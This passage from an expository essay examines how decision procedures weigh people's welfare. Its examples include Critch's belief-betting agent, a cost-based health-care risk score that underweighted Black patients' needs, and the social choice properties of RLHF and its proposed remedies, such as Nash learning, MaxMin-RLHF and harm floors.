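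If the agent reset the weights to equal each year, which might seem fairer, it would always conclude that it was best to wait two more years, and the hotel would never expand. This is Bob's favourite plan, and its total is lower than the original plan's. Resetting the weights therefore favours Bob, while making them equal only at the start lets Alice decide what happens later.

### Agreement in advance

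The main defence of the shifting weights is that both people agreed to them. Alice and Bob each expected to do better from the bet than from half the cake. Critch points out that the agent's policy isn't yet Pareto optimal if there is still a bet that both would like it to settle. Critch and Russell compare this with two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Someone who holds the money and pays the winner isn't treating the loser unfairly.

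But equal starting weights don't guarantee that both people will want the deal. If Bob had thought the probability of rain was 0.5, the robot would have halved the cake in rain and given it all to him in dry weather. Alice would then have expected only 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 she would get from always halving it. They would have had to negotiate different starting weights. Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality isn't enough on its own.

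Bob could also gain by lying. Suppose he thinks the probability of rain is 0.3 but tells the robot 0.5. He would then get half the cake if it rains and all of it if it stays dry, so he would expect 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27 instead of 21. Critch lists getting people to report their beliefs honestly among the unsolved problems.

It is less clear that Alice and Bob would both agree in the hotel example. If the alternative is to leave the hotel as it is, the plan with the largest total makes Bob worse off by 0.28 and Alice better off by 0.89. She could pay him enough at the start to make the plan worthwhile for both, but maximizing the equal-weight sum doesn't require her to.

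### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Mongin objects that an agreement may carry no moral weight if people reach it for incompatible reasons. He calls this "spurious unanimity". In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour, and an international organisation will pay for it. Some people want the bridge because they think it will end the country's traditional way of life. The others value that way of life, and want the bridge because they think it will make life slightly more convenient and change nothing else. Mongin thinks that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge, though it may still be a good idea. The justification would have to come from people's reasons for wanting the bridge, and these conflict.

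An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar problem with voting rules. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may both favour a two-thirds rule because each group believes more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

The cake example shows what is wrong with such agreements. If the probability of rain is p, the bet gives Alice an expected utility of 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). Their total is 30 whatever p is, while halving the cake gives a total of 40. For both to do better than the 20 they each get from half the cake, p would have to be both above two thirds and below one third, which is impossible. So at least one of them is wrong to think the bet is worthwhile, and anyone who uses a single forecast for both will prefer to halve the cake.

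A planner that uses a single forecast can't easily respect every unanimous preference. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes earlier theorems showing that, if people's beliefs differ, a planner who maximises expected utility and always follows unanimous preferences ends up following one person's judgement, which is a dictatorship. Critch's agent avoids this by using Alice's beliefs to calculate her expected utility and Bob's to calculate his.

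Some economists instead restrict the Pareto principle. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) considers averaging people's beliefs and adding up their normalised utilities. For Alice and Bob, the average probability of rain is 0.6, and the robot would halve the cake. Another approach applies the Pareto principle only to outcomes, or where people agree on the probabilities, and lets the planner use its own forecast. Mongin complains that its supporters don't say where that forecast should come from. The choice of forecast makes no difference to the cake, since every forecast favours halving it, but it could matter a great deal to a decision about the bridge.

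Bob can also complain about how the bet treats him after it rains. His forecast may have been right, since something with a probability of 0.3 happens fairly often. Even if he was wrong, he was sincere, and a mistake about the weather doesn't reduce his need for food, or for medicine if the robot were dividing that instead. Alice can reply that if it had stayed dry, he would have taken everything and she would have had the same complaint.

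Her reply seems good enough for a cake the two of them own, provided they understood the bet and had already compared their evidence. It is much weaker if the agent is supposed to promote their welfare, because the bet lowers the expected total on any single forecast. It is also weaker when other people bear the losses. Critch is partly concerned with countries that might share control of a powerful AI system. If a government's forecasts turned out badly, its citizens could lose influence over the system because of a bet they never accepted.

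When two people differ in patience, the agent can come to weigh them unequally even if neither is mistaken. After ten years, a dollar for Bob counts about a thousandth as much as a dollar for Alice, only because he cared so little about that year at the start. By then he may care about that year as much as she does. Whether his earlier consent should bind him depends on how far people may trade away the interests of their later selves.

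## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Alice and Bob could have worked out in advance how their agent would weigh their interests. In the 2010s, many American health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for extra care. The score applied the same rule to everyone, but it gave some patients' needs less weight than others', and nobody had chosen those weights.

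The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want them to go to the patients who would benefit most. This benefit is what "utility" means in this section. It is hard to estimate because it requires predicting how each patient would do both with and without the programme. Health systems instead assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and the score predicted each patient's medical costs as a sign of how sick they would be. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the welfare it is meant to track.

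### Equal scores and unequal health

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to the score. They knew what data it used and what it predicted, and they could compare its predictions with patients' medical records. Their main sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured.

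The score predicted a patient's total medical costs in the next year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The researchers measured health mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

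Their costs, however, were nearly the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059, so checking the score only against costs would have revealed little wrong with it. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Less of the spending on them went on surgery and specialists, and more went on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients.

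Counting the places each group received wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those the hospital put forward automatically, so they might even have seemed favored. But they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients. The researchers simulated repeatedly replacing a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

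No corrected score produced the 46.5%. The swaps relied on how sick patients turned out to be, which a score can only predict.

### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again excluding race. The models differed only in what they predicted about the following year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

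| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged as highest risk. The patients flagged this way also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending.

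Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build similar improvements into a later version.

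### How a proxy changes the weights

Suppose that patient i has need nᵢ, and that hospitals spend kᵢ dollars on this patient for each unit of need. A perfect prediction of cost is then

cᵢ = kᵢnᵢ

Giving a fixed number of places to the patients with the highest scores maximises the sum of those patients' predicted costs, with every dollar counting the same. But that sum is

Σ cᵢ = Σ kᵢnᵢ

so it is also a weighted sum of their needs, in which patient i's weight is kᵢ. If spending per unit of need differs between groups, equal weights on cost are unequal weights on need.

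Suppose there are four patients and two places. Hospitals spend $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group 1 and $750 on patients in group 2.

| Patient | Group | Need | Predicted cost | Gets a place by cost | Gets a place by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 1 | 8 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| R | 2 | 10 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| S | 2 | 9 | $6,750 | No | No |

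R is as sick as P and sicker than Q, but Q gets the place. Someone in group 2 would need to be at 10.7 or above to beat Q's 8.

The score is anonymous with respect to cost, since swapping two patients' costs also swaps their scores, but it isn't anonymous with respect to need. When A got 86% of the resource, or Jon got 80 of the 100, the unequal division at least produced the largest total. Here the two chosen patients have a total need of 18, but the places could have gone to patients with a total need of 20. If benefit is proportional to need, both a utilitarian and an egalitarian should object.

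More accurate predictions wouldn't help R, because the predicted costs in the table are already exactly right. Hiding R's group probably wouldn't help much either, since R's past bills already show that hospitals spend little on R. We could multiply group 2's costs by 4/3 so that their needs count equally, much as the 2023 Circular A-4 gave extra weight to poorer people's dollars. But this would use race directly and treat an average gap as if it applied to every patient. Changing what the algorithm predicts avoids both problems.

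Climate economists who use Negishi weights also give less weight to some people's welfare, but they choose the weights and publish the formula, so Stanton and Lang could object to it. In the health-care case, the weights came from how much hospitals and insurers had spent on people in the past. Somebody did choose cost as the target, which wasn't absurd, because one purpose of the programmes is to save money. Even for that purpose, avoidable cost might have been a better target, because the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and tend to increase spending on things like primary care.

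Random error has a different effect. Suppose the score measured need directly but was off by up to two units in either direction, with the same chances for everyone. R would sometimes lose a place to Q, but P would lose one just as often. Better data would also reduce these errors.

When an algorithm is trained to predict a biased proxy, adding an input can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that this happens if, among people who are otherwise alike, the input tends to rise with the proxy but fall with the true outcome. The result for a single input assumes that the prediction depends on it linearly. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, more information generally helps.

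They tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both of their models predicted cost, but one used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic information, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. For any number of programme places, the 128-input model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients. Among people with the same illnesses, low spending last year predicts low spending next year well but doesn't reliably indicate good health.

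### Audits and American rules since 2019

Checking for this kind of bias may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes *AEquity*, a method for comparing possible targets before a developer chooses one. In a test comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, its developers found that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased target.

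Much of the reform of clinical tools has involved removing race from them. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of specialties and hospitals have abandoned tools that use a patient's race. One such tool is an equation for kidney function that gave different results for Black and non-Black patients. It led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists, according to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights. Removing race from the equation can fix that problem, but it can't fix the cost score, which never used race.

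Federal rules have a similar gap. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025 they have also had to look for tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. As worded in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, this duty would probably cover the 2019 score, but only because the score used age and sex. The duty might not cover a score that predicted cost without those inputs. The letter also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with a patient's recorded race, which the cost score would pass.

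The general ban still applies to such a score. According to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026), a court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity but left the rest in force, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination. However, a new rule ended the department's use of the "disparate impact" test under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Under that test, a neutral policy can be discriminatory because of its effects. The 2024 rule takes some of its specific prohibitions from the Title VI regulations, so a score that ignores race is probably now harder to challenge.

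A hospital that buys a score also depends on the developer for information about how the score works. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of certified health software had to give detailed "model card" information about any predictive tools they supplied with it. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (December 2025), ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed removing this requirement.

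### Stating the utilities instead

Chronic conditions are a better proxy than cost, but some researchers want designers to say whose welfare they are trying to increase and by how much. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that training a model for accuracy already maximises an equal-weight sum of utilities, where a person's utility is 1 if the model's prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Few people would defend this as a theory of welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu propose choosing both the utilities and the weights openly. For the four patients, a designer would have to write down a weight of 0.75 for group 2 and would almost certainly be asked to justify it.

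Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give separate utilities to the organisation making the decisions and to the people it decides about. A social planner then judges how those people's utilities are distributed between groups. The authors aim to work out all the available trade-offs before anyone chooses a policy.

They tried this on German credit data, using the lender's expected profit as its utility. When the planner cared only about the worst-off group and the lender could use a different cut-off for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility. When the planner wanted no gap between groups, the lender's utility fell below 75% of the maximum. Policies that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and a standard measure of fair prediction often did poorly when judged by these utilities.

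Someone still has to measure the utilities, and may get them wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results are highly sensitive to how they define utility. Obermeyer and colleagues say that there is also no single, precise way to measure health. A count of chronic conditions, for example, gives arthritis the same importance as heart failure.

A count of conditions may even repeat the original mistake, because medical records include only what doctors have diagnosed. Suppose that group 2 sees doctors less often and its records show only 90% of its needs. R would then score 9 and get the place ahead of Q, which is an improvement. But someone in group 2 with a need of 8.5 would score 7.65 and still lose to Q. Asking patients how much they need help has its own problems. Rosenfeld and Xu mention the difficulty of getting people to report truthfully, and a patient who wants one of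 a few places has a reason to exaggerate. (People's choices between a language model's answers are an imperfect measure of utility too.)

These are good reasons to check a new target against several measures of health, but they don't justify using cost as the target. The blood tests showed the same racial gap as the count of conditions, and a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on how many conditions a doctor has recorded.

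Even a perfect measure of need would not settle who should get the place. Suppose the programme would improve Q's health by three units and R's by two, because Q's illness responds better to nursing. The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most would then be false. Maximising the sum of benefits would give the place to Q, as the cost score did, while a rule that puts the worst-off first would give it to R.

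## Training language models on pooled preferences

The health-care score estimated patients' needs from what hospitals had spent on them. Developers of language models similarly infer what users want from people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), counts every choice equally, but that doesn't give everyone's welfare equal weight.

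Utility here measures how strongly a user prefers an answer, on a 0-to-1 scale shared by all users, unless a study uses the word differently.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps.

1. People known as labellers read a prompt and two possible answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
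2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into predictions. It puts the chance that a labeller prefers x to y at σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most likely.
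3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' answers differ.

In the ideal case, step 3 multiplies the starting model's chance of giving each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales the chances so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives x and y equally often and x scores 0.36 higher. At λ = 1, the trained model gives x 59% of the time. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, the same small difference in score makes it give x 97% of the time.

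Step 2 pools all the comparisons without regard to who made them. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 100, and a user who labels nothing has none. Wojtowicz and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider users whose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. They prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons gives each of these users the same expected welfare as picking a random labeller for each question and copying that person's choice. People who label more are more likely to be picked, so a developer who decides who labels what also decides how much weight each person gets.

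### Strong and mild preferences

Even if everyone labels the same number of pairs, the comparisons don't give a unit of utility the same weight for each person. Suppose 60% of users prefer x to y by 0.2, and the other 40% prefer y to x by 0.9. On average, y is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, even though most users prefer x.

Suppose also that users sometimes choose the answer they like less, but do so less often when the difference in utility is larger. If a user's utilities for two answers differ by d, the user picks the better one with probability σ(βd). The number β measures how sharply choices respond to utility. As β increases from near zero, users go from choosing almost at random to nearly always choosing the answer they prefer.

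| β | Users who prefer x choose it | Users who prefer y choose it | Comparisons that x wins | Weight on a unit of utility for users who prefer x, as a multiple of the weight for users who prefer y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 71% | 45% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 44% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 59% | 4.3 |

At β = 5, y wins most comparisons and the reward model scores it higher, as a utilitarian would want. At β = 20, x wins 59% of comparisons and scores higher, although nobody's utilities have changed.

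The last column shows why the result reverses. A user affects the result by choosing one answer more than half the time. At β = 20, a preference of 0.2 moves a user's choices 48 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of 0.9, though four and a half times as strong, moves them only 50 points. The comparisons therefore give the milder preference 4.3 times as much weight per unit of utility. The users who prefer y have three times as much utility at stake in total (0.36 against 0.12), so x wins whenever the milder preference gets more than three times as much weight per unit, which happens once β passes about 8.

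Labellers who reliably choose the answer they prefer can make the result worse. Occasional lapses reveal how much labellers care, because people make more of them when little is at stake. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, counting comparisons would find the answer with the highest average utility, but the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as the difference grows. Halpern and colleagues show that with any curve that isn't a straight line, two populations can produce identical results in every comparison and still differ in which answer has the higher total utility. They add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which also removes the difference between a 59% win and a 99% win.

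To treat the comparisons as evidence of utility on a common scale, we have to assume that everyone has the same β. A user with β = 5 and a preference of 0.4 makes the same choices as a user with β = 10 and a preference of 0.2, so people's choices alone can't establish the scale, just as they can't establish Harsanyi's unit.

### The Borda rule

When there are more than two answers, RLHF ranks them in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, provided the developer knows every pair's true win rate and the reward model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against an opponent drawn at random from the same pool, and answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

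If an answer's actual share of wins differs from the share its reward predicts, changing the reward to narrow the gap improves the fit. At the best fit, the two shares are therefore equal for every answer. An answer's predicted share rises with its reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by their actual share of wins.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers. An answer that most people find decent can beat one that some people love and others hate. This is sometimes egalitarian, but the rule only counts wins and doesn't measure how much people lose when the answer they prefer is beaten.

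The rule also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and again 60% prefer x to y. Now suppose the pool also contains a paraphrase of y that everyone thinks is very slightly worse than y. x still wins 60% of the time against a randomly chosen other answer. But y wins 40% of the time against x and always beats its paraphrase, so it wins 70% of the time on average and now gets the higher reward. This could easily happen, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One proposed fix is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

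Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they can't score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the fitted rewards can therefore rank one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which the Borda rule itself satisfies.

### The worst case for average utility

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility a training method can lose by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 would mean that no utility is lost. If each user in the example gets nothing from the answer they like less, y has an average utility of 0.36 and x has 0.12. Choosing x at β = 20 therefore reduces average utility by a factor of 3.

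They assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. They look at one prompt at a time and let the model learn any mixture of answers. Even under these generous assumptions, some loss is unavoidable.

Suppose β = 4.6, so a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose also that 1% of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 99% get nothing from a and 0.0043 from each of the others. Across all users, each answer then wins half its comparisons with any other. If each user makes only one comparison, the developer can't tell which answer is a, and with many answers a guess will probably be wrong. The average utility is 0.0100 for a and 0.0043 for the others, so a wrong guess lowers average utility by a factor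 of 2.34.

For any β, the corresponding factor is

(β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The left-hand side compares two weights of the kind in the last column of the table. Comparisons give a unit of utility a weight of β/4 when the preference is very mild and σ(β) − ½ when it is as strong as possible. The unavoidable loss in average utility comes entirely from this difference in weights. For large β, the loss is about β/2.

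Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit without a reward model. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the model could produce. Suppose most people prefer x to y, most prefer y to z, and most prefer z to x. A reward model has to rank the three answers, while Nash learning can mix all three.

The guarantee follows from the same two weights. Nash learning's mixture must win at least half the time against the mixture with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that its win rate, minus one half, is at most

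(β/4) × (its average utility) − (σ(β) − ½) × (the best average utility)

Since this can't be negative, the best average is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½) times what Nash learning delivers.

| Method | If the model can move any distance from its starting point | If the model has to stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
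| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning's guarantee doesn't make it utilitarian. When x and y are the only options and β = 20, it picks x, as RLHF does, because x wins 59% of comparisons. This choice loses a factor of 3, well within the guaranteed limit of 10.

### Why RLHF can do much worse

The exponential result depends on comparisons that don't resemble what the model will produce. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. Almost all users get 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Three users in 10,000 get 1 from b and nothing from the other two. On average, users get 0.1 from a and 0.0003 from b.

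Suppose c also turns up in comparisons 10,000 times as often as a or b. Almost all the data on a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often, because its three enthusiasts almost always choose it over c, while users who prefer a to b rarely choose a over c. The reward model therefore scores b above a. This would be harmless if the language model could produce c, which has the highest score of all. But suppose the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty for moving away from that model prevents the language model from learning to. With only a and b available, training favours b, which is worth about a three-hundredth as much as a on average.

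Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can be unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently. They leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with capped rewards. They find that in a typical range of penalties, the distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is the largest logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. When the comparisons come from the starting model, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

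Both results can be true because B is a logarithm. If the new bound applied to the example with a, b and c, a loss of a factor of 333 at β = 10 would require a B of roughly 33, which means answer c would have to be about 200 trillion times as common in the comparisons as in the starting model's output. Exponential losses can occur, but only with a mismatch of this kind. A developer who collects comparisons on the model's own answers therefore faces a much lower risk of them than one who reuses comparisons of another model's answers.

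The reply is still weaker than it may sound. In a summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers, the researchers describe the result of matched sampling as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The theorem shows only that RLHF's worst case is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer, and even that guarantee allows a loss of about β/2. If the starting model gives x and y equally often and the comparisons come from its answers, RLHF at β = 20 still favours x.

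Both papers also judge a method by its average utility, so neither result protects a minority whose losses are smaller than the majority's gains. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

A developer who cares about inequality needs to know which preferences tend to occur together in the same person. Imagine one population with tastes spread evenly in all directions, and another divided into two camps with exactly opposite tastes. If each person answers one question, both populations split evenly on every question. Yet the same model response could delight one camp and appal the other, while producing much milder reactions in the first population.

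Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that this is a general limit. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the developer can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utility varies between people. With two comparisons per person, the developer can work out the whole distribution of preferences. In the divided population, for example, a person's second choice is easy to predict from their first. A single comparison can also be enough if labellers report only strong preferences.

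The positive result for averages is compatible with the unavoidable loss in the previous proof because the two rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues scale each person's vector of feature weights to the same length, as the heart-transplant method in the first section did. This treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall, which makes the average easier to find but rules out a population in which a few people care a great deal about everything and the rest hardly care at all.

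The extra data needn't be expensive. Developers may only need to record which comparisons came from the same person, or ask whether a preference is strong or slight. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose also contains information about how much they care. Developers often lose this information by pooling anonymous comparisons.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early response, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024 because they were concerned that RLHF could follow a majority's preferences and ignore a minority's. Their method sorts users into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model for each group. It then applies maximin to the groups by training the language model to raise the lowest group reward.

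Suppose each user in the example gets nothing from the answer they like less. If the model gives x with probability q, the users who prefer x get 0.2q on average, and those who prefer y get 0.9(1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.82, and both groups then get about 0.16. Under maximin, the model therefore gives x most of the time, although the users who prefer y have more at stake.

But comparisons don't show where zero is. If we add 5 to all of one group's rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the same predictions, because it uses only differences between rewards. Maximin compares levels, so the developer has to choose a zero for each group. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at what a person would get if the model chose between two answers at random. On that scale, anything other than a fair coin toss leaves one group below zero, so maximin gives x half the time instead of 82% of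 the time.

The table compares these rules. It measures utility from the less-liked answer, even where a rule uses the coin toss as its baseline.

| Rule | How often the model gives x | Utility of users who prefer x | Utility of users who prefer y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Never | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Highest reward at β = 20 | Always | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Copying a random labeller at β = 20 | 59% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
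| Maximin, with zero at the less-liked answer | 82% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Maximin, with zero at the coin toss | 50% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Highest average, if nobody may fall more than 0.05 below the coin toss | 25% | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

In this example, RLHF with a weak penalty does worst by the utilitarian standard and leaves the users who prefer y with nothing. Copying a random labeller does better on both counts here, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They didn't find this pattern in the data they examined.

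### Limits on harm

The last row of the table is an example of what Wojtowicz and colleagues call harm-bounded alignment. The developer maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare but doesn't let anyone fall below a set floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify using a weighted sum with Harsanyi's theorem, and they prove that maximising it with the floor is equivalent to maximising a different weighted sum without one. Anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets extra weight, and everyone else keeps their original weight.

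In the example, maximizing the equally weighted sum means always giving y, which leaves users who prefer x 0.1 below the coin toss. To keep them within 0.05 of it, the weight on their utility must be three times the weight on other users' utility. The weighted totals for x and y are then equal, so the model can give x a quarter of the time. An objective with equal weights and a floor is therefore an objective with unequal weights, and the floor determines how unequal they are.

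A floor reduces total welfare less when it applies to many questions together. Suppose that on a second question, the users who prefer x stand to gain 0.9 and the others stand to lose 0.2. If the model follows whichever group cares more about each question, both groups do much better overall than they would under a coin toss. The floor then has no effect, although each group loses on one question.

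The researchers tested this on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models, the last with data from 2,387 people. They didn't train a language model, but fitted a set of preferences to each person's choices and calculated how much welfare each rule would give that person. When choices were nearly free of random error, the utilitarian sum, RLHF and copying a random person all left some people worse off than choosing at random would have. Setting a floor kept everyone's welfare at or above the chosen level, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose.

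Most of this loss in welfare came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. If one of them left the data, the floor no longer had to protect that person, and everyone else gained. A utilitarian may see this as a reason not to have a floor, while someone who thinks nobody should have to live with a system that works against them will see the loss as what the protection requires. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't try to settle who should set the floor, but they point out that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm without anyone choosing how.

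They also consider a limit on how much everybody else may lose to accommodate one person. This has the opposite effect, since it reduces the relative weight of people whose preferences can't be satisfied without large losses to others. The two limits could easily apply to the same person.

### Adjustable weights

Developers could also change the weights earlier, when they decide whose opinions to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding and colleagues consider a developer who has an AI system guess most people's preferences and can ask real people about only some comparisons. "Utility" in their study means how accurately the training labels represent a person's preferences, not how well the trained model serves that person.

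Their method has two settings, one that gives extra weight to members of a chosen group and one that gives extra weight to anyone whose preferences the labels currently represent badly. At each step, it collects the answer that would add most to the weighted total. They prove that if every group's minimum level of accuracy is achievable within the budget, some set of weights will achieve all the minimums, even though equal weights may not. As with the floors on harm, guaranteeing each group a minimum generally requires unequal weights.

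They tested the method on invented users with artificial preferences, using the dataset's own labels in place of human answers to 20% of the comparisons. When badly represented people got no extra priority, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the users directed more than a third of the questions to that group. The accuracy of the group's labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-represented tenth both fell. Giving strong priority to badly represented people reduced both these losses and the chosen group's gain.

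These large differences almost disappeared after training. The researchers trained models under four combinations of the settings for two of the regions in their data, and measured how well each model predicted the preferences of the users whose labels it had trained on. No measure varied by more than 0.13 percentage points between settings. Choosing questions well mattered more, as their method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points in the same test. With real answers to a fifth of the comparisons, it also achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from the full set of answers.

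So far there is good evidence that welfare weights change whose preferences the data represents, but little evidence that they change who benefits from the trained model. This may be because a single model learns from everyone's labels, so better labels for one group also help others. The study also used a small model and artificial preferences. Sharper disagreements between people might produce larger effects.

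| Remedy | What it tries to equalise or protect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Average utility, with no special protection for anyone | Proofs |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The reward of the worst-off group | Depends on how the developer forms groups and sets their zeros |
| Welfare weights on data collection | The accuracy of labels for chosen or badly represented people | Large changes in the labels, very small changes in the trained model |
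| Limits on harm | A minimum level of welfare for each person or group | Proofs and calculations from people's choices, with no trained language model |

### Who pays for safety training

Developers also use preference data and examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. The training objective needn't mention language, but *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that it generally burdens people who don't write in English more than those who do.

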